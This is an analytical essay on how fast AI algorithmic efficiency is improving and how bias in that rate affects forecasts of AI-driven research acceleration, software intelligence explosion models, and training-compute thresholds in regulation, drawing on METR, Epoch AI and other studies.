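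Experiments haven't settled how large the productivity gain is. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the real speed-up could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most may be missing from the experiment.

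### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn there was evidence from beyond a single model. METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

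METR had access to data on training compute, which outsiders lacked when they tried to explain Mythos. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That is strong evidence against the first row of the table. The research may still have needed extra compute, because a company can also use more for experiments and for AI agents that write its code. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

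METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on choices in the analysis. Including models from developers other than Anthropic lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In the example with 14 points a year, a pace 1.4 times as fast would raise the residual from 1.9× to 4.5× a year, and one 1.9 times as fast would raise it to 13×.

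The baseline may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about 11 months into the 19-month baseline. Suppose its models improved 2.5 times as fast from then on, in line with Epoch AI's finding, and the pace did not change after October 2025. The recent pace would still be about 1.5 times the baseline average. The one-time jump from reasoning would lower that ratio, because it also falls within the baseline. Even so, part of the 1.9 could come from the earlier acceleration.

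METR's result is therefore stronger evidence of faster progress on Anthropic's index than of faster efficiency gains on fixed tasks. Separating new abilities from old ones that now take less compute would require data that the public doesn't have. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The uncertainty matters when a company sets itself a threshold. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's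 July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Does the 1.7× estimate rest on a residual?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical pace (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The estimate relied on METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled and its guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI, in log points, gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.

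The 1.7× rests on a residual. METR measured how much faster a score was rising, ruled out training compute as the explanation, and judged how much of the remaining speed-up came from AI. It did not divide effective compute by physical compute, so the 1.7× is not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. METR calls its judgment of AI's share substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

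Uncertainty in the score carries over to the estimate. With the share held at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4. The figure of 1.4, which includes all developers, becomes 1.3. Allowing the share to vary would widen the range further.

The result surprised Lifland and colleagues. In their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7× or more by November 2026 had a probability below 4%. They looked mainly for faults in their model, but a result that unlikely can also mean that the measurement was wrong, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 is a good reason to question it. They also stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7× is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Todd, for example, converts a 1.6× productivity gain into 1.2× faster progress.

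### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, according to an October report covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

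That explanation can be tested. If extra compute lifted Argon above the old trend, later models with ordinary growth in compute should return to it. An outsider who knew Argon's compute and how steeply the index rises with compute could also check whether the extra compute was enough to explain the gain.

Argon did not stand out against other companies' models. It debuted ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. A model can be above its own company's trend and still be behind the frontier, as often happens when a company is catching up. As with Mythos, a chart of one company's models is weak evidence about the whole field.

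In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If gains are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work and still only keep progress from slowing.

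Kavukcuoglu also spoke after more models had been released. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18, most of which came out after the October report. But the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they aren't four successive advances at the frontier. Calling AI "a major factor" identifies a cause but doesn't give a rate. To show acceleration, Google DeepMind would have to add the later models to its index and find a rise that their compute doesn't explain.

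### What laboratories could report

Companies could settle much of this by publishing a few figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One, which is close to fixed-task efficiency, is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, including on tests of AI research. They want separate figures for training and inference, either for each company or for the whole industry. They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, though accurate figures might require a company to train models it has no other use for. Focusing on gains from post-training could reduce the cost.

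A percentage reduction is a poor unit for detecting acceleration. If efficiency gains rose from 3× to 10× a year, the published reduction would rise by only about a third, from 67% to 90%, while efficiency growth would more than double, from 1.10 to 2.30 log points. Companies should report log points or the multiple itself.

Chan and colleagues point out that the metric leaves out the best attainable performance. Scoring 50% on a test could get cheaper every year while the best score stayed at 75%. The metric also doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. If publication were voluntary, they expect that leading companies would advertise good figures and lagging ones would hold theirs back, so an average of the published figures would be too high. An industry-wide figure would avoid this bias if every company had to contribute.

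Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help identify the causes of an apparent speed-up. They want the training compute, including post-training, of models released after 2024. They also want efficiency estimates at several scales, which could show whether the speed-up comes from using an old invention in larger training runs. To learn how much AI contributes, they ask companies to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and inference. They found no data on inference used for research. The compute metric that Chan and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap, and a shift toward internal inference would be a sign of automation.

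Even with those figures, it would be unclear how well AI labor can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Judging a specific claim of acceleration requires less evidence than this. A company could publish the total training and inference compute for the models before and after the supposed change. It could also measure each year how much compute its current methods need to reach the same earlier score, and publish question-by-question results on an unchanged test.

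Secrecy is an obstacle, but a smaller one for these figures than for most internal data. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Other developers could learn little about how to build a model from the ratio between the compute needed to reach an old score this year and last year. If a company considers even its compute totals too sensitive, an outside evaluator with access like METR's could check them and publish only the ratio.

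## What the bias does to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use efficiency rates to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and whether AI research could then speed up by itself. Bias in the rate matters more for the second question, because the answer depends on whether a ratio is above or below 1.

### The returns ratio

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find. Researchers estimate this from the past, using growth rates in log points a year:

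returns ratio = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs

A ratio of 1.28 means that each doubling of all the research ever done makes AI 2^1.28, or 2.43, times as efficient. The same chips then do 2.43 times as much research per month. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.43 = 0.82 times as long, and every later doubling takes 18% less time than the one before. This self-sustaining acceleration, which much of the literature calls a software intelligence explosion, requires a ratio above 1. At a ratio of 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and progress slows down.

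Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures research inputs by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown by about 0.86 log points a year (2.4×) since late 2022. The table shows the ratio at that growth rate and at his upper figure of 1.15 log points a year, which also counts the compute used for experiments.

| Efficiency gain per year | Log points | Ratio, inputs growing 0.86 | Ratio, inputs growing 1.15 | New ability needed to bring the 0.86 ratio down to 1 |
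|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 3× | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 22% |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 63% |

The last column gives the share of the log gain that must be new ability for fixed-task efficiency to grow only as fast as the inputs. An estimate of 3× a year falls below the threshold of 1 if new ability makes up more than 22% of its log gain. For an estimate of 10×, the share must exceed 63%. Nobody has measured this share. In the invented example with the capability index, new abilities made up 4 of the 6.2 unexplained points, or 65%, which would be just enough to bring the 10× estimate below the threshold.

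The choice of inputs matters as much as the bias does. Counting experiment compute as an input puts the ratio for the 3× estimate below 1, even without a correction for new abilities. But Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year, which would put the ratio for 2.5× at 4.4. He also acknowledges that his growth rates come from different periods, so a ratio of 1.07 is indistinguishable from 1.

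### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for too little on another. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is its output per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

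Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping because the tasks that only people can do limit research output. The baseline elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.61. At that value, an unlimited supply of AI work on half the tasks raises research output to at most 2^(1/0.39), or about 6, times what the human staff could produce alone. Output can rise further only if AI learns to do more of the tasks.

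Capability gains alone are not enough because the chips can supply only a limited amount of labor, which a more capable AI spreads over more tasks. If the chips do as much work as the human staff, total research can at most double, however many tasks AI can do. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers.

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the one already described, with fixed-task efficiency in the numerator. His pooled rate of 2.5× a year gives 1.07. For the capability ratio, he estimates how fast the human-only share of research shrinks:

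- METR's time horizon has grown 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that to better methods.
- From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The corresponding exponent is 1.31.
- The human-only share therefore shrinks by 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year.

Dividing 1.16 by 0.39 × 0.86 gives a capability ratio of about 3.5. The 0.39 accounts for tasks being partly substitutable, which means the human-only share doesn't have to shrink as fast as research inputs grow. The exponent of 1.16 is poorly supported because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52, but the capability ratio is still about 1.4.

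To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

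He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

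Because so much depends on one rate, a moderate bias changes the result a good deal. The efficiency condition held in 56% of his draws. Whitfill and colleagues got a residual of 3.5× a year from time horizons. If that were the typical rate and the spread stayed the same, the condition would hold in about 81% of draws. At 10× a year it would hold in about 99%, and the capability condition, which held in 85%, would become the main constraint. If a fifth of the log gain in the 2.5× were really new ability, the efficiency condition would hold in about 36%.

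### Counting one gain twice

Using the 3.5× residual in this model would be a mistake even if the estimate were accurate. Whitfill and colleagues derived it from the growth of the time horizon, and Tadepalli already uses that growth for the capability condition. When better methods lengthen the horizon from eight hours to sixteen, AI can do more of the research tasks in his model. If an analyst also converts the longer horizon into compute and calls the result efficiency, the same chips can also do more work on the old tasks in the model. But success at sixteen-hour tasks doesn't show that a data center can run more copies of the AI on one-hour tasks.

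A residual from a capability index has the same problem, since some of its growth comes from tasks that no earlier model could do. The double counting also errs in the more dangerous direction for a forecast, because it inflates the ratio closest to its threshold with evidence about the ratio with a wider margin. Tadepalli's pooled rate mostly avoids this because it comes from studies that hold the task and the score fixed.

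The bias also matters for policy. Tadepalli suggests that a government could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration by limiting efficiency gains, and calculates that lowering the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough at his baseline. If efficiency grew 10× a year, the ratio would have to fall by 63%. If much of that 10× were new ability, a 63% cut would be far harsher than necessary.

### Models with a single measure of progress

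Eth and Davidson, who draw the boundary between efficiency and capability differently from Tadepalli, have good reason to use the whole residual. They start from AI that has already automated all AI research, so no human-only tasks remain. Their model represents research effort as one number, which rises when AI researchers become better or more numerous. The model has no separate term for new abilities, so including them in the residual doesn't count them twice. Leaving them out would understate the benefit of better methods.

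These models, however, treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher, the assumption Tadepalli set out to avoid. They also need an estimate of how much research effort rises when training efficiency improves. If doubling training efficiency raised research effort by only 50%, the ratio would have to exceed 1.7, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also uses a single measure. Tadepalli lists their estimates of the ratio as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are probably misspecified, and they call for experiments. A commenter on their post would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research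 tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They relied mainly on how fast AI has become more efficient at a fixed level of performance. If new abilities belong in a single-measure model, that choice was conservative.

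In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project expects any such acceleration to come mainly from research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The project models whether AI's taste would improve faster than new ideas became harder to find. Researchers can't determine this from an efficiency rate, even an accurate one, because better taste could make each experiment more valuable without lowering the compute needed for an old task.

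### Ho's 10× and the limits set by compute

Many estimates of the returns ratio use the rate of about 3× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for pretraining. Ho now thinks 10× is closer to the truth when all training compute, including post-training, is counted. In his essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, he writes that this should raise estimates of the ratio several-fold. But the change raises efficiency growth from 1.10 to 2.30 log points a year, which makes the ratio only 2.1 times as large. His 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year corresponds to ratios from 0.81 to 4.5 at Tadepalli's rate of input growth, so it includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

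Ho has doubts about a rate as high as 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs don't look that different. A comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same compute, implies only 2–5× a year. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains could explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure they are large enough.

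Scale-dependent gains weaken the case for acceleration. If efficiency rose partly because developers used old inventions in larger training runs, that part of the growth would stop once compute stopped growing. In the extreme case, only the gains that don't depend on scale would continue. Tadepalli estimates those at 0.09 log points a year for pretraining from 2012 to 2023, which would give a ratio of 0.10. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out most improvements in data and assumes that nobody would find another design as good as the Transformer. But it shows how much of a high ratio could come from growth in compute, which a self-sustaining acceleration could not rely on.

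Given both corrections, Ho now considers an acceleration less likely. He leans toward expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. He is uncertain partly because AI might make large gains just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which may not require larger training runs.

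Compute for experiments may also be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula for research that needs both labor and compute. With a substitution parameter of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold (2^(1/0.2), or 32, if labor and compute have equal weight). With a parameter of −1 and the same weights, the limit would be 2-fold. Such a limit applies however high the returns ratio is.

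The evidence on how easily labor can substitute for compute is contradictory. Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that finds an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when the compute measure covers all research, which means that labor substitutes easily for compute. When the measure covers only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, which means that extra labor can't replace missing compute.

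### A 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product of three terms:

returns ratio × growth in research effort per index point × index points per log unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns ratio at 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They use 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for the last term. The condition then holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

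For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

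This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed efficiency gain of 3× a year, and it reverses at about 7× a year. With Ho's figure of 10× and the same growth in inputs, the threshold would be about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

New abilities belong in this calculation because the model has a single measure of capability. But Cunningham and colleagues take the 3× from a study of pretraining loss and the slope from the index, and these don't match well. Efficiency gains of 3× a year would add 7.1 points a year to the index, while the index's recent residual is only 4.2 points a year. Using that residual lowers the returns ratio to 0.59 and raises the threshold to about 26%.

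The 9% figure is no more reliable, because the fourfold estimate is very likely too high and covers only staff productivity, not total research effort. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be 17% a point, above their threshold.

### How the assumed rate moved a date

An error in the efficiency rate can change the date a forecast gives, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast shows. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI with human-level abilities. She then projected when developers would have that much effective compute, with a median date of around 2050.

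Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200% (3×). Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×. In log points, the efficiency rate accounts for about three quarters of the gap, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a median of 2043, but with Epoch AI's numbers it gives 2030.

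Suppose developers have to increase effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years at 3.6× a year and about 12 at 10.7×, so a large error in the rate moves the forecast date a lot. A moderate error moves it less. If 22% of the log gain in the 3× efficiency gain were new ability, and the analyst corrected only the efficiency rate, the 12 years would become about 13. The same correction would lower the returns ratio for 3× from 1.28 to 1.

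Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate, based on AlexNet, that efficiency improved 1.7× a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a broad ability that no system yet has. That judgment accounts for about a third of her error in the rate. The rest came from relying on AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target on which efficiency improved more slowly than in language models.

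She also treated steady improvement separately from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown had estimated that effective training compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They suggested that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100× or more. Over six years, 25× is 1.7× a year and 100× is 2.2×. The higher figure is arguably more relevant to forecasting when AI will gain an ability it has never had.

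Forecasters can also err by multiplying too many rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines 4.5× a year from physical compute, 3× from pretraining methods and 3× from post-training, and concludes that progress is as fast as if training compute were growing more than 30× a year. At 30×, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about eight years. The post-training figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic, with no published reasoning. Many new abilities come from post-training, so the combined rate describes progress at the frontier better than it describes the fall in compute needed for an old ability. An analyst who replaced the pretraining rate with a residual from time horizons would count part of the post-training gain twice.

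### Training-compute thresholds in regulation

Some laws and proposed treaties apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. As methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less compute and stay below the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyzes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a threshold and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. Efficiency gains would force governments to keep lowering the threshold and to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett concludes that such an agreement would also have to restrict research on better methods. If a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

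The relevant rate here is the catch-up rate. Barnett cites estimates of it from 3× to 60× a year, and the table shows what they imply for a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

| Catch-up rate per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10× | 12 months | 10²² FLOP |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe over three years because the trends behind the 60× are so short. At 10× a year, a threshold would have to fall a thousandfold in three years to keep covering the same ability.

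A regulator who relied on a residual that contains new abilities would misjudge how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls. In the invented example, the residual was 2.6× a year and fixed-task efficiency grew 1.4× a year. The regulator would expect the compute needed for the old ability to fall about 18-fold in three years, but it would fall less than threefold. With real data, the regulator may well underestimate the fall instead, since recent catch-up estimates exceed most residuals. The regulator's estimate should include any part of that difference that comes from distillation, because a developer who copies a dangerous ability from an existing model has still obtained it.

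Regulators who want to identify the most advanced models need different information. To judge whether the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is still set at the right level, they need to know what a model trained with that much compute can do this year, including things no model could do when the law was written. The gain in capability at fixed training compute, measured in index points or on particular dangerous tasks, is more useful for this than a multiple of compute.

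Money and skill also affect who can catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines an efficiency gain of 3× a year with hardware that gives 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cautions that large training runs also require talented researchers, so access to enough compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

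Governments have been working with lower rates than the catch-up data suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used 3× a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of 2× to 6× a year, based on one 2024 study. That range is close to the interval in the preprint by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but far narrower than the 1.5× to 64× a year in the published version.

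Bengio and colleagues call efficiency estimates highly uncertain and note that better algorithms can also make new abilities possible. Even so, at Tadepalli's rate of input growth, the range of 2× to 6× a year gives a returns ratio between 0.81 and 2.1. The same range implies that the compute needed for a known ability falls tenfold in 15 to 40 months, compared with 12 months at 10× a year.
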